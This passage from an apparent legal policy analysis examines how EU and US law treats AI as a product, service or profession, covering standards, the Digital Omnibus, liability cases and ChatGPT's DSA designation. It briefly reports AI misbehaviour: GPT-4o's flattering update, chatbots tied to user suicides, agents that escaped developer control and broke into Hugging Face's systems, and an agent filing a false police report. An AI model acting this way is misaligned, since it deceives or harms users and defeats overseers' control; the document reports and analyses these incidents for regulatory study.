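EN 18286 avoids most of these difficulties because it is a *process standard*, which specifies how an organisation should work, whereas a *performance standard* specifies what the product must achieve. A process standard might require the CV program's provider to choose a measure of bias, test for it, record the result and name the person who approves a release. A performance standard would set the largest acceptable difference in scores. Two providers could follow the same process and release programs with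 very different levels of bias.

Pouget and Zuhdi argue that many AI standards focus on processes such as governance, transparency and human control because nobody has a reliable method for verifying the inside of a machine learning system. They cite a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre that rated the maturity and detail of all eight promising AI standards it examined as middling or poor. That assessment predates EN 18286, a quality management standard, but even a good standard of that kind does not supply the missing performance tests.

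Process checks are still useful. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents ANEC's view that the new standard turns legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes. An inspector can establish whether a company tested for bias, who saw the results and whether anyone acted on them. A process also remains in place after an update, when old test results may no longer apply. Product law already uses this approach in module H, where a notified body assesses the maker's whole quality system.

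The maker of an infusion pump can combine a good process with established limits on the dose. OpenAI, by contrast, had a process for testing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but no test for flattery. A process standard might have required OpenAI to record its expert testers' doubts and explain why it released the update anyway, but it could not have set a limit on flattery.

### Whether the Code of Practice gives a presumption of conformity

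The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice first, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

The Code's legal effect is weaker than a presumption of conformity, though it has caused some confusion. In its questions and answers, the European Commission describes the Code as a way for providers to "demonstrate compliance", and it has presented the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. This can sound like a presumption of conformity, but the Commission's general FAQ treats the presumption as an added benefit of standards. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus settles the point by stating that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

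Harmonised standards and common specifications can both provide a presumption of conformity, but the Code of Practice cannot. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only harmonised standards can do so, which is correct about the Code but overlooks common specifications.

A company that follows the Code can use that as evidence of compliance, but the Commission does not have to presume that the company complies, whereas it would have to if the company followed a harmonised standard. Following the Code also does not show that a recruitment system built on the company's model meets the high-risk requirements, because the Code covers only the duties of model providers.

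### The Digital Omnibus postpones the rules

The high-risk requirements were due to take effect for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, and Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. Parliament's timeline dates adoption to 29 May, but the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the two June dates.

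The requirements will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to Recital 40, they were delayed because standards, common specifications and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Lawmakers feared that companies would face much higher costs if the requirements applied before these were in place. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

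Lawmakers moved machinery to the part of Annex I where the AI requirements do not bind manufacturers directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the requirements apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Under ordinary product law, new rules would apply to each new unit. With this exception, a recruitment program launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor launched a month later would need one. The exception also gives the first provider a reason to avoid major improvements. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

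*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The Omnibus leaves most of those demands in place, so the criticism is fair on that point, but the changes for machinery and enforcement are more than cosmetic. More time should help standards bodies finish their work on recruitment programs and other systems with a stable task, but it will not by itself produce a pass mark for a general assistant.

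### The AI Office and the national authorities

The Digital Omnibus also changed who enforces the rules. The AI Office already supervised general-purpose models, and it now has exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities still supervise most other systems, including AI in regulated products. They also supervise systems in some sensitive areas, such as critical infrastructure and the courts, even where the same company made the model and the system.

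Two similar recruitment agents may therefore have different supervisors. If OpenAI sells one built on its own model, the AI Office supervises it. If a company in Berlin builds the other on OpenAI's model, a German authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. The German authority would have to understand how the agent behaves, but OpenAI might hold much of the relevant evidence.

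Customers usually remain under national supervision. If a hotel in Lisbon used OpenAI's agent, a Portuguese authority could investigate the hotel but would have to ask the AI Office to investigate OpenAI. The office would have up to four months to say whether it would act.

The AI Office is also responsible for any outside assessment that these systems need before sale, such as one for emotion recognition. It must delegate the work to notified bodies, which the providers pay directly. After the sale, the Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, order a recall and impose fines. For general-purpose models, it has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

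## 2021 to 2026: liability law and the line between product and service

The AI Office can fine a company or order a recall, but it cannot award money to someone injured by an AI system. Courts do that under liability law, and how much the injured person has to prove depends on whether the system counts as a product. Under *strict liability*, the maker of a product must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took all reasonable care. A service provider is usually liable only for *negligence*, so the injured person must show that it was careless.

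American lawyers often explain carelessness with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a filter that helps a chat assistant recognise medical emergencies would cost €20 million a year and prevent ten injuries of €1 million each. The filter costs more than the €10 million of harm it would prevent, so the company is not negligent if it leaves the filter out, and the ten injured people bear their own losses. If a court instead held the company strictly liable because the assistant was defective without the filter, the company would owe them €10 million. It might still decide not to build the filter, but the cost would fall on the company and its customers.

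### Wrong advice in a newspaper

On 31 December 2016 the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung published a column by a herbal medicine expert who recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column gave the treatment time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product.

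The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20* (2021), usually called *Krone*, that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A defect has to lie in the product's inherent characteristics, and the advice was a service that the paper only carried. The publisher, printer and author were not strictly liable, although the reader could still sue under national rules on fault. The court had drawn a similar line in an earlier case, in which a faulty heated mattress burned a boy during surgery. *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), by the barristers' chambers 2TG, explains that the hospital had bought the mattress from a supplier and was simply a service provider.

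An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answer, like the horseradish column, does harm only if somebody acts on its words. But the newspaper's paper and ink had nothing to do with the mistake about the hours, whereas a chatbot's answer results from the model's training and the software around it. The comparison works best when an assistant quotes a faulty medical website word for word. If the website gives a time in minutes and the assistant's summary changes it to hours, the software has introduced the error.

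### The 2024 directive

The court decided *Krone* under the 1985 product liability directive. Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and recital 13 names AI systems. The same recital preserves the result in *Krone* by stating that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book.

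The directive does not settle which side of that line a chatbot's answer falls on. Recital 17 excludes services as such, but treats a digital service as a component if a product needs it to perform a function and the manufacturer controls it. One example is the supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Traffic data is information, so lawmakers evidently did not mean to exclude every injury that information helps to cause. That favours treating a dangerous answer as a defect in the assistant, though courts have yet to rule on it.

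Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning after release. A company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and a company cannot exclude its liability by contract.

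Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they placed the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under their control, and they keep control as long as they can supply updates. Suppose OpenAI had released its flattering April 2025 version of GPT-4o under these rules, and the flattery had caused a user a medically recognised psychological injury. OpenAI could not have defended itself by arguing that the version it launched in 2024 was harmless. To prove the April version defective, the user would have needed more evidence than OpenAI's later release of a better version, because under Article 7 a better version alone does not make the earlier one defective.

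A large update can also change which law applies. Under the new liability directive, a substantial modification creates a new product, even if the original manufacturer makes the change through an update. An assistant launched in 2024 and substantially modified in 2027 would therefore probably come under the new directive, even if the Commission's guidelines still treated the model inside it as the same model.

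### Easier proof, for some kinds of harm

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

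A further presumption, particularly suited to AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under Recital 48, the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut all these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control could not have revealed the defect.

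An injured person can claim against several companies in a supply chain. If a firm builds a health app on another company's model, the model counts as a component of the app. If a defect in the model makes the app defective, the model's developer is liable alongside the firm. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company without working out each one's share, which removes part of the many-hands problem that Gardhouse and colleagues describe.

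Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not qualify, so a job applicant cannot claim if a CV-ranking program rejects her because of her age.

The EU has harmonised product liability for AI, contrary to what some commentators write. The product liability directive covers AI systems, and Article 3 forbids member states to adopt stricter or looser rules, with limited exceptions. The EU has not harmonised liability for fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on that subject on 28 September 2022, the same day as the product liability reform, as Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell recounts. It would have given claimants access to evidence about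 high-risk systems and, in some cases, made courts presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims outside the product liability directive still depend mainly on 27 sets of national rules.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

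American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have usually applied it to tangible things. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had talked at length with chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that the chatbots' words were protected speech.

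On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products, and earlier judges had rejected strict liability for video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books that allegedly inspired violence or suicide. But in 2022 a Florida court held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a case about whether it had distracted a driver who then hit someone. That claim concerned the app's design, not ideas it expressed.

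Conway applied the same distinction. Garcia complained about what the chatbots had said about sex and suicide. She also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from such design defects. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model and helped to integrate it. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech.

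The free-speech organisation FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's constitutional analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. Both criticisms have merit, because the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and did not decide whether the app was defective. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case on undisclosed terms, so no jury or appeals court reviewed the distinction.

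The distinction between ideas and design choices works for age checks, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot says. It is harder to apply to human mannerisms, because a chatbot displays them through its words. A developer shapes those words through training, so a lawyer can describe almost any harmful answer as either an idea or a design choice.

### The cases against OpenAI

Later plaintiffs have relied on more than the argument that a chatbot is a product. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. On 3 February 2026 a judge ordered their case coordinated with other Californian lawsuits under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior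 Court, 2026).

OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". According to the National Law Review, this description would decide the matter if a court accepted it. That would probably end the strict liability claims, but the negligence claims could continue. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, expresses doubt that courts will extend strict liability to language models, because they have typically viewed software as a service. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

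Social media cases suggest that plaintiffs can win without settling that question. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* observes that American courts increasingly ask whether a claim concerns familiar design choices, such as warnings, defaults and safeguards. A company that eventually wins on the law may first have to hand over internal tests and risk assessments.

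The cases against OpenAI multiplied during 2026. In September the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. On 14 October eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits, and many of their accusations resemble earlier ones against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

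In October, Texas also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, but under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Such laws generally prohibit misleading customers about services as well as goods, so Texas may not have to show that ChatGPT is a product.

### The AI LEAD Act

The US Congress could settle whether AI is a product by passing the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would define every AI system as a product and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court. Its definition of harm is broader than the EU's and includes financial and reputational injury. According to the National Law Review, it would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier,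 which could raise questions of fairness.

If a developer did not specify an intended use, courts would infer one from the market it targeted and how it distributed the system. This resembles paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, under which silence also counts against the provider. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The definition of "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours that appear during development, so a developer could not avoid liability for them by saying it never designed them.

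The bill is less clear about what makes an AI system defective. For claims based on careless design, the injured person would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. The strict liability provision refers only to an unreasonably dangerous "defective condition" and gives no test for identifying one. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

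### Harmful medical advice from a general assistant

Suppose a teacher in Lyon returns from a long flight with a swollen calf and shortness of breath. She describes her symptoms to a general chat assistant released in 2027, and it replies that she has probably strained a muscle and should rest for a week. In fact she has a blood clot, which travels to her lungs and permanently damages them. The developer tells customers in its terms not to rely on the assistant for medical advice. In a similar case in 2026, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

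Under the EU directive, the teacher would first point out that the assistant is software and therefore a product. The developer would cite *Krone* and argue that information caused her injury. If the court rejected that argument, the terms would not protect the developer, because people predictably ask assistants about their health. The teacher could request the developer's test results for similar symptoms and any earlier complaints. If this evidence were too technical for her to prove a defect, she could try to show that one was likely. The developer might reply that she had not mentioned her shortness of breath, or that she had ignored the assistant's advice to see a doctor. The court could reduce her compensation if her own negligence contributed to the injury.

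Her case would be harder if the court treated the answer as a service, because she would have to prove that the developer had been careless, for instance by releasing the assistant without medical tests or ignoring reports of missed clots. If the developer had consulted doctors, tested thousands of cases and corrected the errors it found, she could lose even though the advice was wrong. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions would not help her. A doctor who gave the same advice would be judged under malpractice law, which compares the doctor with competent colleagues.

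In an American court that followed *Garcia*, she would do better to challenge the assistant's design than its sentence about a strained muscle. Her lawyer might argue that the developer should have built in a check that sends people with these symptoms to an emergency department. The developer would respond that her complaint was really about what the assistant said.

### Liability without a declared purpose

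The teacher's claim does not depend on whether the developer ever described the assistant as a medical tool. This is the main argument for strict liability as a remedy for the gaps in the AI Act. A regulator who wants tests before sale has to know what to test, but a court judges whether a use that has already happened was foreseeable. An exclusion that spares a developer the high-risk duties would protect it much less against an injury claim, so the developer would have a financial reason to look for dangerous uses that no regulator had listed.

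Strict liability may also apply to some systems that a company never sells. The directive covers products that a manufacturer makes for its own use and puts into service commercially in the EU. If a developer's internal agent in Dublin deleted a stranger's family photographs, that person might have a claim. But Hugging Face could not have used the directive after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, because companies cannot claim under it.

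Compensation also comes too late to prevent the first injury, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. So although liability gives developers a reason to try to prevent foreseeable injuries to individuals, it is a poor substitute for the AI Act's systemic-risk rules or the continuing duties a service regulator could impose.

### What to compare the assistant with

A more fundamental objection is that identifying a defect requires a standard of comparison. An infusion pump that delivers 50 millilitres when the nurse enters 5 violates its specification. A general assistant has no specification that lists the correct answer to every question. Its users also share the same model, so a court cannot compare one faulty unit with thousands of sound ones.

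Suppose the assistant wrongly reassures 20 of every 10,000 people who describe a blood clot. A telephone nurse might wrongly reassure 50, while a more cautious version of the assistant might wrongly reassure only 5 but send many healthy people to hospital. The assistant looks safe compared with the nurse but not with the cautious version. The directive refers to the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, but does not specify which comparison determines this level of safety.

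If one serious mistake were enough to prove a defect, every assistant would be defective, and developers would in effect insure their users against wrong answers. If a court accepted 20 mistakes in 10,000 as normal, the 20 people affected would get no compensation, however badly they were hurt. Weighing the benefits of a more cautious version of the assistant against its drawbacks would bring back much of the Learned Hand formula, and strict liability for design would become hard to distinguish from negligence.

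Courts have faced this difficulty before, with medicines that help most patients and injure a few. They can compare an assistant with its earlier versions, with competing assistants or with the same model behind an extra safeguard, and disclosure would give them the test results they need. Until a harmonised standard sets an acceptable error rate, judges would have to set it case by case. They can do that only if cases reach judgment, and *Garcia* settled before any court had decided how safe a chatbot for teenagers has to be.

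## Regulating AI as a continuing service

People normally use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through a website or an app, and the provider's own computers produce the answers. The provider decides which version of the model responds and can change it overnight, record what users ask, close an account or switch off the whole service. In April 2025, OpenAI found that its new version of GPT-4o flattered people. It restored the old version for everyone in about a day, whereas a pump maker would have needed weeks to get its pumps back from hospitals.

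Product law puts many duties before the sale because a manufacturer loses most control over a product after selling it. A service provider keeps control for as long as customers use the service, so the law can impose duties throughout that period.

### An early account of AI as a service

*Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (Cobbe and Singh, 2021) gave the first full legal account of this arrangement, nine days before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It examined companies that run AI on their own servers and let customers build it into applications. These providers hold considerable power because many applications depend on functions that only the provider can change.

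Under EU data protection law, a *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* only follows a controller's instructions. Cobbe and Singh argued that AI providers are often joint controllers with their customers for parts of the processing, and so share responsibility for it. They also concluded that when customers break the law, AI providers cannot use the protection that EU law gives to some online intermediaries, such as hosting companies, because the provider's system does part of the work of the customer's application.

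Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2024) found that generative AI companies tend to present themselves in their terms as neutral intermediaries. By contrast, the Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company and its chief executive operate, control and maintain ChatGPT, as well as design and sell it.

Providers' control over their services also lets them watch for misuse. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) points out that customers can sign up and start building without speaking to the provider, so the provider has few chances to ask what they are doing. It suggests that providers should govern the use of their services more actively.

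### A right to updates and a right to leave

The EU already has a law for digital services that change during a contract. The Digital Content Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/770, has applied since January 2022. It covers consumers who pay for a digital service and many who provide personal data instead of money.

The service has to match its description in the contract and perform as well as consumers can reasonably expect from services of that type. The provider must also supply the updates needed to keep it that way. If a subscriber complains of a fault during the contract, the provider normally has to prove that the service met these requirements.

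Article 19 allows a provider to make changes that go beyond maintenance only if the contract permits them and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the provider explains the change clearly. If a change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the provider must also give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can leave without charge within 30 days. The consumer does not have this right to leave if the provider lets them keep the old version and that version still meets the required standard.

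Suppose a translator in Vienna pays €240 for a year's access to a chat assistant. After five months, the provider replaces the model with a cheaper one that is noticeably worse at Hungarian. The translator can cancel and get back €140 for the remaining seven months, provided she subscribed as a private individual. If she subscribed for work, the directive protects her only if her country has extended it to such customers.

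Current contracts fit these rules badly. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people answered the same list of questions about each set of terms. All six companies promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. None described its service's features clearly or promised any level of accuracy, even to paying customers.

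A consumer can ignore contract terms that contradict the directive. But if the contract doesn't describe the service, a court can only ask what people reasonably expect of a chat assistant. It would then have the same trouble finding a standard of comparison as a court deciding whether the assistant is defective.

The remedies are also modest. If a subscriber had complained about the flattering GPT-4o, the directive would have offered a repair, a lower price or the right to end the contract, and left compensation for any injury to national law. The directive works better for customers who notice that the service has become worse, but most of the people at risk enjoyed the flattery, so they would not have complained.

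### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, does not rely on customers to complain. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each of these services must assess its systemic risks every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must also reduce the risks, pay for a yearly independent audit and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

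On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess risks including illegal content and harm to minors, elections and users' mental well-being. ChatGPT is the first chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), and 28 services have been designated in all (Slaughter and May, 2026, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*).

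The designation names ChatGPT, but only part of ChatGPT fits the DSA's definition of a search engine, which is a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the designation threshold. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users, since the assistant often answers without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not appear to have separated its functions in the decision.

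It is therefore unclear whether the duties cover ordinary conversation. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messages, which suggests a narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for a wider one, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and the chat function may be one. The scope would matter to the teacher in Lyon who asked about her swollen calf. Her answer came from the designated search engine if the assistant looked up her symptoms on the web, but it may fall outside the designation if the assistant relied on what the model had learned in training. She would probably not know which had happened.

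The DSA mainly adds outside scrutiny to what the AI Act requires. Approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks and check whether its countermeasures work. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Other researchers can use only data publicly accessible on the service, which is likely to be less useful for a chatbot than for a social network because conversations are private. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of the advertisements in ChatGPT.

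Under the DSA, OpenAI might still not have assessed the GPT-4o update before release. The company expected the update's effect to be subtle, so it would have had little reason to treat the update as critical, which would have required a prior assessment. An auditor could have asked about it later in the year.

### Unfair practices, with no need to classify AI

Laws against unfair business practices apply to what a company does, whether it sells goods, services or neither. California's version, section 17200 of its Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits used it to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits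 want a court to bar the companies from further developing their most advanced models.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs object to. Two are building AI that improves itself and building AI that is at least as capable as people. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. As evidence, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own warnings and a series of incidents, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

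Three days later the state brought its own case under the same section, announced in the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The case concerns only OpenAI, and mainly the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control, but removed safeguards from its experimental models and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

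The state does not have to show that anyone placed these models on the market, a requirement that makes the AI Act so hard to apply to the same events. The state's claim about misleading assurances is also easier to judge than a claim that an assistant is unsafe, because a court can compare OpenAI's statements with its records without deciding what error rate is acceptable.

However, it is hard to accuse a company of misleading anyone if it promises nothing. A provider can similarly avoid the AI Act's recruitment rules by excluding that use. The nonprofits have a harder case because they need a judge to find that developing advanced AI is itself unlawful or unfair. Under California law, private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property because of the practice, but the attorney general does not have to meet this condition. Neither case appeared to have produced a ruling by early December.

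Other governments combine legal theories. Florida's suit of June 2026 pleads unfair trade practices alongside negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, as Claims Journal reports. As of mid-November, the judge had not ruled on the request. A court that granted such an order would have to supervise AI research itself or appoint someone who could.

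### Models that nobody operates centrally

The service frame depends on the provider's continuing control of the model. Once a user has downloaded a copy of the weights, the developer cannot update that copy, see what the user asks it or switch it off. A user who runs the model at home has no service provider, and the Digital Content Directive mostly excludes open-source software that consumers get without paying.

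Regulators could turn to the websites that host such models. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) describe how platforms such as Hugging Face make user-uploaded models easy to obtain, and call these platforms one of the hardest problems in platform governance so far. Moderators can watch a video to decide whether it is illegal. A model may also contain illegal material, but it is a tool with many possible uses, and the host may not know what people will do with it.

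The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider how a company releases a system when deciding who should carry which duties. For a downloadable model, this favours product law, because the developer's one good opportunity to test the model and add safeguards is just before release. After that, the developer is in a worse position than a pump maker, since it may not know who has a copy.

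### Customers who control the deployment

Many people use a general-purpose model through another company's app. The provider runs the model, but the company that makes the app writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and decides what to do with the answers. If a bank gives an agent permission to move money, the provider may see the requests that reach its servers without knowing how large the payments are or whether an employee checks them.

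The customer, by contrast, knows how the model is used but did not build it. *Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examines how AI services can lead to bias or other harm once they are built into an application for end users. The provider can also change the underlying model while the customer's app stays the same. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, considered how to divide accountability in such supply chains in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, three years after Cobbe and Singh proposed joint responsibility.

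Service law gives business customers less protection than it gives consumers. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that the Data Act, which among other things helps customers switch between cloud companies, also covers models that providers sell to businesses as a metered service. A right to switch is useful to a company whose supplier has made its model worse, but it does little for a job applicant whom that company has already rejected and who has no contract with either the company or its supplier.

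### What a user count measures

A threshold of 45 million users is based on reach, which makes sense for harms that grow with the audience. If an update caused a mental health crisis in one user in a million, it would cause about 159 crises at a service with 159.1 million users and two at a service with two million.

For other harms, what a model can do matters much more than how many people use it. One person with a model that can help design a pathogen may be enough to cause serious harm. A developer might offer its most dangerous model to only a few hundred vetted customers, and the DSA's strictest rules would not apply to that service because it would have too few users. A company that uses a model only among its own staff offers no service to the public, so regulating it requires company-level duties like those California has adopted. The AI Act's computing threshold has faults, but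 it does follow capability to some degree.

### How much the AI Act already does

Defenders of the product framing can reply that many of the AI Act's detailed rules already treat AI as a service. The Commission applies the Act to models that customers can access only through an API, and providers of the most capable models and of high-risk systems have duties that continue after release.

The Act is also meant to work alongside the DSA. Under recital 118, when a model is part of a designated search engine, the Commission should presume that the DSA's risk management satisfies the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI may therefore be able to use one assessment of ChatGPT's effect on elections under both laws. It would probably still need a separate assessment of the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

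This reply is persuasive about timing, since both frames now impose duties before and after release. The frames differ more in who can use them. Under the AI Act, most information goes to authorities and to companies that build on a model, whereas the Digital Content Directive lets a subscriber cancel and the DSA lets outside researchers check a provider's account of its own risks. Lawmakers could add such rights to the AI Act without first deciding that a model is a service. Adding the Act's tests for dangerous capabilities to the DSA would be harder, because the services that most need testing may have very few users.

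## Regulating AI as a profession

Doctors, lawyers and psychotherapists do work that nobody can specify in advance. A patient may have a combination of symptoms that no textbook describes, and two good doctors may treat it differently. Lawmakers therefore control who may do the work, and courts later compare what a doctor did with what a competent colleague would have done. Some scholars want to apply this method to AI, and Utah has begun to try it.

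In the United States, a new doctor passes exams and then treats patients under supervision for several years. The licence covers a *scope of practice*, the tasks its holder may perform, so a nurse may do some of a doctor's work but not all of it. In a malpractice case, the *standard of care* is what competent members of the profession would have done. Under *Bolam*, an English case from 1957, a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts is not negligent, even if other doctors would have acted differently. Professionals also owe duties of loyalty, so a lawyer cannot represent both sides in a dispute. A licensing board can put a professional on probation or revoke the licence, even if no one sues.

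These rules support one another. An exam covers only a sample of the work, supervisors notice some of what it missed, and the board deals with problems that appear years later. None of this requires a list of correct answers, which neither a profession nor a general assistant has.

Writers on AI have proposed three ways to regulate it as a profession: to license the AI system, to hold its developers to a professional standard, or to require the company behind it to be loyal to its users.

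### Licensing the system

The US FDA regulates clinical AI as a medical device and has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argue that language models used for diagnosis and treatment fit poorly into this framework, and ask whether regulators should license them like clinicians.

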